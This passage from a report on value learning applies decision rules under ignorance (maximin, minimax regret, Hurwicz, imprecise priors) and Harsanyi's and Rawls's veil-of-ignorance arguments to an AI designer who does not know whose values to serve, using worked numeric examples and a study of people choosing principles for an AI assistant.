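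Cotton-Barratt replied that Armstrong had to match each option with an outcome before he could describe the uncertainty, and suspected that a different matching would lead to a different recommendation. Armstrong answered that it wouldn't. In the vending machine example, if we take C's wiring as the standard and assign a 60% chance to the reverse wiring, X is still worth 6.

That answers the objection about matching, but Cotton-Barratt was right to suspect a hidden assumption. C's scores could equally well be 0, 10 and 20, which would not match D's. Armstrong has to rescale one list first, and his only reason for choosing a particular scale is that it makes the two lists agree. The argument therefore assumes that preferences with the same pattern have the same strength. Suppose one person is choosing between three flavours of tea, while another person's three options determine whether she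 can get out of bed without help. Their scores could follow the same pattern, but few people would conclude that the two care equally. A designer who knows only the patterns can reasonably treat matching ones as equally strong, but doing so applies the principle of indifference to strength.

A commenter on *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* also doubts that rearranging options is a real symmetry. An arbitrary rearrangement ignores that some outcomes are much easier to bring about than others, and that parts of a strategy depend on what the agent observes.

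Even if one accepts the argument, it covers few cases. It doesn't apply to any pair from A, B and C, because their middle scores differ (6, 4 and 5). It also can't help a designer choose among range, mean-to-maximum and variance, because if every option counts equally, these rules depend only on the list of scores and so all treat C and D alike.

The permutation argument counts against the random dictator rule. With D at 60% and C at 40%, someone who holds D ends up 4 points short of her best under a random dictator, and someone who holds C ends up 6 points short. Dividing by those gaps raises D's loudness from 60% to 69%, but under the permutation argument it should stay at 60%. Armstrong calls the argument suggestive and doesn't claim that it proves any rule correct. If it is sound, it rules out the only one of the four rules that W does not affect.

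## How can a system choose without assigning any probabilities?

A designer who can't justify equal weights, or any others, could decline to set weights at all. Under *complete ignorance*, she lists the candidates but gives them no probabilities. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) argued that no probability distribution can represent this state, because someone in it has the same degree of belief in an uncertain possibility as in each of its parts. In the five-person example, she would be as unsure whether the principal holds B as whether the principal holds either B or C. The probability of "B or C" is the sum of the probabilities of B and C, so all three could be equal only if they were zero. Degrees of ignorance don't have to add up to 1, so the earlier contradiction about red, black and blue objects does not arise.

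Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, rank decision problems by how much the decision maker knows about the possible states of the world, which in value learning are the candidates. She may have probabilities for the states, an ordering of them by plausibility, a bare list, or no list at all. They use "complete ignorance" only for the last case, but many other writers use it for a list without probabilities, as this report does.

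### Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule

*Maximin*, proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the option whose worst score under any candidate is highest. *Minimax regret*, proposed by Leonard Savage, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951 for situations in which, according to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he thought the evidence too sparse to support probabilities. His rule scores an option $o$ by a weighted average of its best and worst cases:

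$$H(o) = \alpha \max_U U(o) + (1-\alpha)\min_U U(o)$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the rule is maximin, and at 1 it depends only on the best case.

| Option | Worst score | Best score | Regret under A, B, C | Largest regret | Hurwicz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 0, 10, 10 | 10 | 10α |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 4, 6, 5 | 6 | 4 + 2α |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 10α |

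Maximin and minimax regret both pick Y. They have to agree here because every candidate's best score is 10, so regret is always 10 minus the score. The Hurwicz rule picks Y if α is below 1/2. Above 1/2, it ties X with Z, even though three of the five people want X.

The two cautious rules can also disagree. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives an example in which one act yields 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, while another yields 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second act, which gains 1 point in the first state but gives up 10 in the second. Minimax regret picks the first act because its largest regret is 1, compared with 10 for the second act.

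### Why duplicated candidates change nothing

John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares rules like these by the axioms they satisfy. All of them satisfy *symmetry*, which makes the labels on the candidates irrelevant, and *domination*, which ranks an option above any other that scores lower under every candidate. The axiom that distinguishes ignorance from equal probabilities is that deleting a duplicate candidate, one that gives every option the same scores as another, must not change the choice. Eric Maskin's *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) describes this as the property that best captures complete ignorance, because it means that dividing one candidate into several duplicates has no effect.

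Suppose only X and Z are available. X scores 10, 0 and 0 under A, B and C, while Z scores 0, 10 and 10. B and C now agree about every option, so the designer can delete C. That leaves X with scores 10 and 0, and Z with 0 and 10. Swapping the labels A and B gives each option the other's scores, so by symmetry the options are equally good. The argument still holds if a million people hold A and one person holds B.

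The other scores don't matter either. An option that scores 10, 5 and 0 is at least as good as X, which scores 10, 0 and 0, and no better than an option that scores 10, 10 and 0. This last option has the same scores as Z in a different order, so it is exactly as good as Z, and therefore as X. The option that scores 10, 5 and 0 must then be as good as X too. Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in general that a rule which meets these conditions, and ranks any two options without regard to the rest of the menu, can depend only on an option's best and worst scores. Ben Larbi and colleagues later obtained the same result, from different axioms, for someone who has no list of states.

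The duplication axiom removes much of the counting problem. Equal weights led to X when the designer counted people and to Z when she counted distinct value functions. Maximin gives Y either way, and nobody can gain influence by entering the same value function several times. But the axiom also removes any reason to favour what many people want, since a value function held by a million people counts the same as one held by a single person.

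Whether deleting a duplicate is acceptable depends on what the duplicate represents. If the designer has written down one value function twice, deleting a copy loses nothing. If the second copy stands for another person, deleting it discards evidence about who the principal is likely to be. If the five people share the system, deleting it denies someone a say in the choice. So the axiom suits a designer who has no idea how common each value function is, but not one who has even a rough survey of her customers.

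The axiom also conflicts with other plausible conditions. Gustafsson (2022) proves this in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* with a short argument that fits the running example. Suppose we add an option S that scores 10 under A and B and 0 under C. X and Z are equally good by the argument above, provided that adding S doesn't affect how they compare. S and Z are equally good by symmetry, because each scores 10 twice and 0 once, so X and S must be equally good. But S scores the same as X under A and C, and 10 points higher under B.

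A defender of maximin could break the tie in favour of S, but the ranking would then no longer be transitive, because S would be better than X while both were exactly as good as Z. *Lexicographic maximin* avoids this by comparing the worst scores first, then the second worst if those are equal, and so on, but it violates the duplication axiom. It ranks Z above X if the designer counts distinct value functions, because Z's second-worst score is 10 and X's is 0, but it ranks X above Z if she counts people.

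| Rule | Unaffected by duplicate candidates | Prefers what is better under one candidate and worse under none | Ranks two options without regard to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hurwicz | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | No |
| Lexicographic maximin | No | Yes | Yes |

Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule depends on how one divides up the states, so this dependence can't be a special objection to equal weights. He suggests treating two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, though he admits this would probably produce an enormous number of states. Applied to value functions, his suggestion would treat two people's values as the same only if they agreed about every possible option. Hardly any two people do, so a designer who followed it would end up counting almost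 every person separately.

### Maskin's theorems and rules for groups

If the designer gives up the duplication axiom, she still needs a way to choose between equal weights and lexicographic maximin. Maskin showed that both rank options consistently and satisfy symmetry and *admissibility*, the preference for S over X. Both also satisfy *independence of non-discriminating states*, a condition Maskin introduced into this subject, under which adding a candidate that is indifferent between two options doesn't change how they compare. Ordinary maximin fails this condition. If a sixth person scores X, Y and Z all at 0, every option's worst score is 0 and maximin can no longer pick Y.

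The remaining axioms concern what the scores mean. Equal weights are the only rule that satisfies the shared conditions together with *continuity*, which rules out sudden reversals when scores change very slightly, and *linearity*. Linearity requires the choice to stay the same if the designer multiplies everyone's scores by the same positive number or adds the same amount to all of them. (Maskin's statement of the theorem leaves linearity out, but his proof uses it. Without it, a rule that added up the cubes of the scores would also qualify.)

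Maskin derives lexicographic maximin by replacing continuity and linearity with *ordinality*, which requires the choice to stay the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order. The designer may therefore use the fact that 6 under A is more than 4 under B, but not how much more. Given enough distinct levels of value, only lexicographic maximin and its optimistic mirror image, which starts from the best scores, satisfy ordinality and the shared conditions. Adding *weak pessimism*, the requirement that one doesn't always choose as if the best outcome will occur, excludes the mirror image.

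Maskin proved the result by translating it into social choice. Each state becomes a person, and an option's score in that state becomes that person's welfare.

| Choice under ignorance | Choice for a group |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Anonymity: it doesn't matter which person has which welfare |
| Admissibility | Strong Pareto principle: helping someone and hurting nobody is an improvement |
| Independence of non-discriminating states | People who are indifferent between two options don't affect how the group ranks them |
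| Equal weights | Utilitarianism, which maximises total welfare |
| Lexicographic maximin | Helping the worst-off first, a generalised form of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle |

Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* derives the utilitarian result directly and explains how the two group rules differ. Utilitarianism satisfies continuity, and lexicographic maximin doesn't. Suppose one policy gives two people 5 each, and another gives the first person 4.999 and the second 1,000. Lexicographic maximin picks the equal policy, but picks the other if the first person's 4.999 rises to 5. However, it satisfies an equity condition that utilitarianism violates. Under this condition, a change that affects only two people is no worse than no change if it makes the worse-off person better off and still leaves her below the other.

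The reasons for treating everyone or everything symmetrically don't carry over from one setting to the other. A designer treats the candidates symmetrically because she has no information to distinguish them, while a group treats its members symmetrically because it thinks they should count equally. Applied to a group, the duplication axiom would count a thousand people with identical interests as one person, which would be very odd. Maskin's theorems do help the designer in one way, by replacing a vague choice between boldness and caution with a question about her data. If she can compare the sizes of differences between candidates, she has grounds for equal weights, and if she can compare only levels, she has grounds for lexicographic maximin.

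### Sets of priors and bargaining

Most designers know something, even if they can't settle on exact probabilities, and they can represent what they know with a set of priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one of the priors. Suppose the designer is confident that A's probability is between 1/3 and 3/5, and splits the rest equally between B and C. The priors at the two ends of the range recommend Z and X.

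Klaus Nehring (2000), in *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance*, proposed treating the extreme priors as parties to a negotiation. His rule, simultaneous expected utility maximisation, picks the agreement they would reach under the bargaining solution of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. That solution gives each party the same share of the distance between a fallback and the best result it could hope for. If the parties have to settle on a single option, the nearest equivalent is to make the smallest share as large as possible:

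$$\max_o \min_p \frac{E_p(o) - d_p}{b_p - d_p}$$

Here $E_p(o)$ is the expected value of option $o$ under prior $p$, $b_p$ is the best expected value available under that prior, and $d_p$ is the fallback. The table uses the worst expected value on the menu as the fallback.

| | Expected value if A has 1/3 | Share | Expected value if A has 3/5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.33 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
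| Y | 5 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| Z | 6.67 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Y wins because it achieves at least half of what is achievable under each prior. If the system may randomise, it can do slightly better by choosing Y five times in six and Z once in six, which achieves a share of 0.58 under both priors. In the limiting case of complete ignorance, the set contains every prior. The extreme priors are then certainty about A, about B and about C, so the bargaining is between the candidates themselves. Y wins again, with a smallest share of 0.4.

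Because each party's share is a fraction of its own range, rescaling one party's scores doesn't change the agreement. But adding a terrible option to the menu can still change the choice, as it did under range normalisation. If the menu includes W, which A scores at −90 and the others at 0, A's fallback under complete ignorance drops to −90, even Z gives A a share of 0.9, and the system switches to Z. The system could first remove any option that everyone likes less than some other option. That would exclude W, but not an equally terrible option that B liked slightly better than Z. Nehring accepts that his rule depends on the whole menu, and defends this because the rule is meant to find a compromise rather than an option that wins every pairwise comparison.

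The choice of set also affects learning. If the principal picks Y over X and people make mistakes one time in ten, the range for A's probability falls from between 1/3 and 3/5 to between 1/19 and 1/7, and every prior in the set now favours Z. But if the set contains every prior, some start so close to certainty about A that they remain almost certain after any number of such choices. The range then still runs from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this *inertia*. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses arguments by Roger White and Aron Vallinder that inertia defeats the purpose of using sets of priors, which was to have beliefs that reflect only the evidence. Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of sets of priors avoids the problem.

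Inertia is a strong reason not to start a value learner from complete ignorance. If the principal sometimes makes mistakes, their requests never entirely rule out any candidate. A system that applied maximin to every remaining candidate would go on choosing Y even if the principal asked for Z every day for a year. To avoid this, the designer has to exclude the most extreme priors, which requires some judgment about probabilities.

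### Extreme candidates, scales and menus

A designer who assigns no probabilities still has to list the candidate value functions. If the list contains every possible value function, all options have the same worst score, so maximin can't rank them, and the earlier bound still applies to minimax regret, which leaves a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. She therefore has to leave most value functions out, and without probabilities she can't include a doubtful one at a low weight.

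One extreme candidate can therefore determine the decision. Suppose the designer adds a candidate F that scores X, Y and Z at −30, −50 and −40. Each option's worst score is now F's score, so maximin picks X, however implausible F may be. Rescaling F to run from 0 to 10 changes its scores to 10, 0 and 5. Every option then has a worst score of 0 and a largest regret of 10, so all three tie under both maximin and minimax regret. Lexicographic maximin would pick Z, the option with the highest second-worst score. Under equal weights, F would have a probability of 1/4, and the designer could lower that probability if she thought F unlikely.

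Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's axioms don't require the system to defer to F. If F's possible scores all lie below those of the other candidates, a rule that ignores F and applies maximin to the rest also satisfies the axioms, and it picks Y. Symmetry is the only axiom that compares scores between candidates, and it has no effect when F's scores don't overlap with the others'. If the ranges do overlap, the axioms and one additional axiom single out maximin. More surprisingly, they also find that singling out minimax regret requires the same overlap, although minimax regret uses only differences between scores under the same candidate.

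The scales matter for the choice as well as for the axioms. Subtracting 100 from all of A's scores switches maximin from Y to X without changing anybody's preferences. Minimax regret is unaffected by that subtraction, but it picks Z if the designer multiplies A's scores by less than 0.6, Y for multipliers between 0.6 and 2.5, and X above 2.5. The choice moved through the same three options under equal probabilities. So these rules don't solve the problem of comparing preference strengths. They may even make it worse, because a mistake about one candidate's scale can decide the outcome when no probability limits that candidate's influence.

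Minimax regret also depends on the menu. Suppose the designer adds an option Q, which A scores at 18 and B and C score at −5. The largest regrets become 10 for X, 12 for Y, 18 for Z and 15 for Q, so the system switches from Y to X because of an option it doesn't choose. Maximin still picks Y. One argument for the switch is that Q shows the people who hold A could have hoped for more than the original menu offered. But Q might be an option that nobody would seriously consider, and anyone who controls the menu could add it just to cause the switch.

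### Bounding regret as preferences change

Regret is easier to control in a system that acts many times. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game that lasts for $T$ rounds. In each round, the human has a preference $\theta_t$ that only she can see, and she takes an action, which the assistant sees before choosing its own. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The preference can change arbitrarily from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. The regret guarantee holds for every such sequence, so it requires no prior over preferences.

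They measure success by comparing the pair's total reward with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to Hurwicz's):

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta_t)$$

Here $\pi_H$ turns preferences into human actions and $\pi_A$ turns human actions into responses. For $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, the algorithms keep this gap to roughly $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. If the human and the assistant agree in advance on a code for signaling changes in her policy, the gap falls to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, or 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds.

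In this method, the human rarely revises her plan, so that her actions keep a stable meaning. The assistant adapts quickly, running a separate learning program for each action she might take. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the benchmark in this way unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised programs could solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. It is not known whether they can.

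The guarantee fails if preferences respond to what the human and assistant have done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant must name the human's current preference, but the human has one fewer signal than there are preferences. With three preferences and two signals, the best fixed policies would succeed in at least two-thirds of rounds, but an opponent who picks each preference after studying the earlier rounds can limit the pair to success in half. With ten preferences and nine signals, by the same argument, the pair falls about 0.07 per round short of even the 63% benchmark, however long they play. Real people's preferences also change in response to their assistants, though not in order to defeat them. For example, a robot that tidies the desk every day may alter how much its owner cares about tidiness.

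Two other assumptions limit how useful the result is to a designer who doesn't know whose values to serve. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which a value learner usually can't. The human's part of the algorithm also uses the full record of earlier preferences, so a series of strangers could not carry it out. Unlike minimax regret over candidates, the benchmark weights preferences by how often they occur, because it adds up rewards over rounds. A preference that occurs in 6,000 rounds out of 10,000 therefore has more effect on the best policy than one that occurs in ten.

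## Is not knowing whose values apply the same as standing behind a veil of ignorance?

Maskin's theorems matched rules for choosing under ignorance with rules for choosing on behalf of a group. Moral philosophers have used a similar link to argue about fairness by asking what rules someone would choose for a society without knowing which member of it she would be. A designer who doesn't know which person her system will serve seems to be in a similar position. If she is, she can use the many existing arguments about how to weight people.

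### An equal chance of being anyone

In 1953 Harsanyi proposed that a judgement about how to distribute income is impartial if the person making it doesn't know her own place in the distribution. He took this to mean that she has an equal chance of every place. William Vickrey had made a similar argument in 1945, and later compared the person choosing to an immigrant who must pick a country before knowing what she will earn there.

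Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, explains how Vickrey's thought experiment differs from Harsanyi's. Vickrey's immigrant keeps her own tastes whatever position she ends up in. From 1955, Harsanyi required his observer to judge each position by the tastes of the person who occupies it. If she imagines being a devout Hindu who eats beef, she must judge this to be as bad as the Hindu would, whatever she thinks of beef herself. A designer who asks what she would want from a robot if she lived in a customer's house may be following Vickrey without noticing, by imagining that every customer shares her own tastes, such as a liking for tidy desks.

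Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out Harsanyi's argument as a theorem with three assumptions. The observer's preferences among gambles over who she will be are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. She ranks policies as she would if she had an equal chance of being each person. And when she is certain to be a particular person, she ranks policies as that person does. Social welfare under a policy $p$ is then the average

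$$W(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(p)$$

where $U_i$ is a utility function that represents person $i$'s preferences. In the five-person example, a designer who thinks each person is equally likely to be the principal does exactly the same sum, so the observer also picks X, by 6 to 5.4 for Y.

Harsanyi didn't need a separate premise that people deserve equal weight. The forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* interprets him as arguing that it would be irrational for someone who didn't know who she would be to weight people unevenly.

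### Rawls's refusal to assign chances

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls placed the people who choose a society's principles behind a "veil of ignorance". *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* lists what it hides from them, including everyone's status, race, gender, abilities and psychological dispositions. Rawls accepted probabilities that had some objective basis, but he thought people behind the veil had no such basis. He also refused to let them assume equal probabilities instead.

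Rawls argued that people behind the veil should compare principles by their worst outcomes, for three reasons. They can't judge how likely they are to end up in each position, they would care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and some of the alternatives could be intolerable. He concluded that they would put equal basic liberties first. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes his condition that inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", and must attach to positions open to everyone.

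A designer who adopted only the rule about the worst-off would pick Y, which gives everyone at least 4. Rawls's first reason may well apply to her, if she has no data on her customers. The other two depend on what she is building, and neither applies to a robot that tidies desks. An owner whose papers are misfiled will be annoyed, but her life will still be tolerable. People in the example also care about doing better than the minimum, because the scores already measure how much they care, and someone who holds A gains as much by going from 6 to 10 as from 2 to 6. Rawls's reasoning fits much better when a system could ruin somebody's life.

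*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that Harsanyi and Rawls each expected all rational people to agree on his own rule, and that critics asked how anyone could know this. The critics' doubt was reasonable, because two careful thinkers had started from ignorance and reached different rules.

### Lerner's argument for an equal split

The economist Abba Lerner had already used ignorance to argue for equality in *The Economics of Control* (1944). A planner has a fixed sum to divide between two people. One has utility function $U$ and the other has $V$, but she doesn't know who has which and treats the two possibilities as equally likely. Both functions are *concave*, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

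Let $h$ be half the money. If she gives one person $h + t$ and the other $h - t$, the expected total is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\tfrac12\left[U(h+t)+V(h-t)\right]+\tfrac12\left[V(h+t)+U(h-t)\right]\\
=\;&\tfrac12\left[U(h+t)+U(h-t)\right]+\tfrac12\left[V(h+t)+V(h-t)\right]\\
\le\;& U(h)+V(h)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line only regroups the terms. The third holds because the average of a concave function at two points is never more than its value at their midpoint. An equal split gives $U(h)+V(h)$, so no other split has a higher expected total.

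Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, describes a case in which 100 dollars is divided between two people. One gets $x$ points from $x$ dollars, and the other gets $\sqrt{x}$.

| Split | Total if the person with the larger share has $x$ | Total if that person has $\sqrt{x}$ | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 and $50 | 57.07 | 57.07 | 57.07 |
| $75 and $25 | 80.00 | 33.66 | 56.83 |
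| $99.75 and $0.25 | 100.25 | 10.24 | 55.24 |

Lerner's argument doesn't depend on how the two people's utilities are scaled relative to each other, because multiplying $V$ by any positive number leaves both brackets in the second line at their largest when $t$ is zero. The economist Amartya Sen later extended the result to any number of people, and to measures of social welfare that are not simple sums, as long as they are concave and treat people alike.

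Lerner's planner wants to help both people and doesn't know their tastes. The designer in the five-person example knows everyone's tastes but doesn't know who counts, and this changes the answer completely. Suppose a robot with $100 to spend knows that Ann gets $x$ points from $x$ dollars and that Bo gets $\sqrt{x}$. One of them is its principal, with equal chances. If it spends $a$ dollars on Ann and the rest on Bo, the principal can expect

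$$\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12\sqrt{100-a}$$

This is largest, at 50.1 points, when Ann gets $99.75 and Bo gets 25 cents. An equal split is worth 28.5 points. The scales matter again, since multiplying Bo's scores by 20 would lead the robot to spend everything on him. Lerner's argument would help with a robot that two housemates share, if it had ten spare hours a week and couldn't tell which of them had more use for its time.

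### Ignorance without equal chances

The economist Ian Little objected to Lerner's use of equal probabilities, arguing that "From complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow." Stewart tested this objection by replacing the equal probabilities with the set of all possible probabilities for who has which utility function. Several decision rules can handle such a set, and the table shows four of them applied to the $100 case.

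| Rule | Allows $50 and $50 | Allows $99.75 and $0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Yes | No |
| Pick the option whose highest expected value is highest | No | Yes |
| Allow any option that is best under at least one prior | Yes | Yes |
| Apply the previous rule, then pick the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Yes | No |

So complete ignorance does have implications, but they depend on the decision rule. Stewart proves that the two cautious rules allow only the equal split if the measure of social welfare is strictly averse to inequality. That is a moral assumption, so the equal split doesn't follow from ignorance alone. He adds that if choice under ignorance can permit leaving someone with 25 cents, one might doubt that it is a good test of fairness.

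Gajdos and Kandil (2008), in *The ignorant observer*, made the same change to Harsanyi's argument. Their observer considers every probability distribution over who she might be. From axioms about her preferences they derive the rule

$$V(y) = \theta \min_i V_i(y) + (1-\theta)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i(y)$$

where each person's utility $V_i$ has the same range and $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the rule is Harsanyi's average, and at 1 it looks only at the worst-off person, as Rawls did. They conclude that impartiality can't settle the dispute between the two men, and they recommend a value in between.

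The people in the running example already have the same range, from 0 to 10. X scores $6(1-\theta)$ and Y scores $5.4 - 1.4\theta$, so Y scores higher once $\theta$ is above about 0.13. A designer who gives even a fifth of the weight to the worst-off will therefore choose Y, as Rawls would. Gajdos and Kandil treat $\theta$ as the observer's attitude to imprecise information, which varies from one observer to another. The designer must then decide whose attitude the system should have, which is much like her original question of whose values it should learn.

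The equal ranges come from an axiom under which everyone could in principle be equally well off. Gajdos and Kandil consider the objection that a disabled person might not be able to reach the same level as someone else. They reply that the alternatives could include one in which she is not disabled. Like other rules that use ranges, this one therefore depends heavily on which extreme options someone lists.

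Their general rule can also use partial information. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of going to one of the three people who hold A, and otherwise could go to any of the five. Within each group, the probabilities are unknown. The worst expected value is 5 for both X and Y. If the designer instead spreads the unknown chances equally, X is worth 8 and Y 5.7. The rule therefore favors X for every $\theta$ below 1, so a little evidence about the buyers can decide the choice even when the designer is very cautious.

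Richard Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, questions whether an impartial observer may be especially cautious about unknown probabilities. He considers uncertainty about the state of the world, whereas Gajdos and Kandil consider uncertainty about who one is. He shows that some weak requirements of rationality, impartiality and concern for individuals imply that the observer must be neutral towards uncertainty. They also rule out any differences in what is good for different people, which seems a serious drawback. Someone who wants a cautious observer would have to give up one of the requirements.

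### From impartiality to an average

Mongin breaks Harsanyi's reasoning into steps and finds several of them weak. Harsanyi moves from being impartial to not knowing who one is, and from there to having an equal chance of being anyone. Mongin thinks that neither step follows logically, and that the second is especially easy to criticise because it is the principle of indifference again. He argues that defending equal chances on the grounds that people deserve equal treatment would make the theorem assume much of the conclusion it was supposed to support.

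Two observers can disagree even if each has an equal chance of being anyone, because calculating an average requires them to compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. In Mongin's adaptation of La Fontaine's fable of the banker and the shoemaker, the banker would rather be poor and light-hearted like the shoemaker, who would rather be rich and worried like the banker. Each understands the other's life perfectly and respects the other's tastes, yet they rank the two lives in opposite ways.

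Harsanyi thought that the laws of psychology would settle such comparisons, because every observer who knew them would calculate the same satisfaction for each person in each situation. Mongin answers that observers can agree about how satisfied someone is without wanting to be that person. Without Harsanyi's assumption, each observer ends up with her own average, and so with her own version of utilitarianism. The equal weights also depend on how one scales each person's utility function, and that person's preferences don't determine the scale.

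Mongin's own version of the theorem replaces the equal chances with each observer's subjective probabilities, which he shows how to infer from her preferences. This determines the weights, but they will usually be unequal. Unequal weights are a problem for a moral theory, since an observer's hunch about who she might turn out to be is no reason to give that person more say. But they suit a designer with one unknown principal. If she thinks Alice is twice as likely as Bob to have bought the robot, Alice's values ought to get twice the weight. The revised theorem therefore describes the designer's situation better than that of the moral observer for whom Harsanyi devised the original.

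### Ignorance that can end

Someone who steps behind the veil gives up information on purpose. A judge who knows she is rich, for example, sets that fact aside because it might bias her. The designer, by contrast, lacks information she needs and should get it if she can. In the first section, a question that revealed the right candidate was worth up to 4 points, but behind the veil the same question would be worth nothing, or would let the judge cheat by recovering what she had set aside.

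For this reason, some ways of representing ignorance work behind the veil but fail in a value learner. Inertia is a strong reason not to start a value learner from the set of all probabilities, but Stewart points out that it does no harm behind the veil, where there is nothing to learn.

The veil of ignorance covers everyone affected by a decision, but the principal may be only one of those people. Suppose a robot can vacuum at night, which scores 10 for its owner and 0 for the neighbour, or by day, which scores 7 for the owner and 8 for the neighbour. The designer may not know who will buy the robot, but she is choosing among possible owners, and the neighbour is not one of them. If every possible owner has the same two scores, the robot will vacuum at night. An impartial observer with an equal chance of being the owner or the neighbour would choose the day, which has an average score of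 7.5 rather than 5. A designer who relies on her uncertainty about the principal to make the system fair will therefore protect only the people who might have been the principal.

Rawls had another objection to averaging, which is much weaker when there is a single principal. According to *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, he thought utilitarians wrongly apply the principles for trade-offs within one life to trade-offs between different people. Someone may reasonably accept a hard year in exchange for a better one later, but that does not show that it is reasonable to give one person a hard life so that someone else can have a better one. Similarly, a single unknown principal could accept the gamble that X offers her, but in a shared household X sacrifices two people for the benefit of the other three. The objection applies again when a company ships the same policy to many homes.

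The designer's ignorance resembles the veil most closely when she must choose one policy for many people and can't change it later. If the system serves one person and can ask that person questions, the arithmetic may still match Harsanyi's, but the arguments about fairness give the designer little reason to prefer one prior to another.

### What people choose for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested the veil on people choosing how an AI assistant should behave. The researchers, mostly at DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

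Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were computer programs, which all but one of the studies presented as people. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the members in the sparsest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the densest fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others learned it only afterwards.

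The *odds* of a choice are the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off.

| Study | Set-up | People recruited | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic task | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger, preregistered repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Game played in real time | 891 | 2.2 |
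| 4 | Participants told that the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Options labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a 50% share to 72%. The two large studies are the best guide, since the first study's estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 37.6. The fifth study suggests that wording matters. In the other studies, the beneficiaries of one option were described as "most disadvantaged", and without such descriptions the veil had no clear effect. But the fifth study was small, so it may have missed a modest effect.

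Participants then received a new field at random and said which principle they would want for another round. Weidinger and colleagues looked at those who now stood to lose by repeating their choice. Among them, in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. In both groups, most people who had chosen the largest harvest changed their choice.

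Weidinger and colleagues consider this persistence an advantage of the veil, partly because an AI system aligned with stable preferences would need less updating. That makes sense for a principle of fairness, but the same persistence would be a fault in a value learner. If a robot chose Y as a compromise and then found out that its only principal holds A, it should switch to X, which would gain her 4 points.

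The researchers also asked people to explain their choices. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views. They conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and doesn't just make them cautious. The evidence is suggestive, but people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged has an obvious reason to call that choice fair. If the veil works by making people think about fairness, it is also odd that it had an effect in the fourth study, where the others were all bots.

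The experiment is closer to Harsanyi's set-up than to Rawls's, because participants received one of four fields at random. Collecting as many trees as possible therefore offered the highest expected bonus, yet most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. If they understood the odds, this counts against Harsanyi's prediction. The harvesting bonus was at most £1.50, so an extra penny would hardly have been worth more to someone in a poor field. Participants could choose between only two principles, which may have exaggerated the support for Rawls. In earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, people favoured a compromise that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total.

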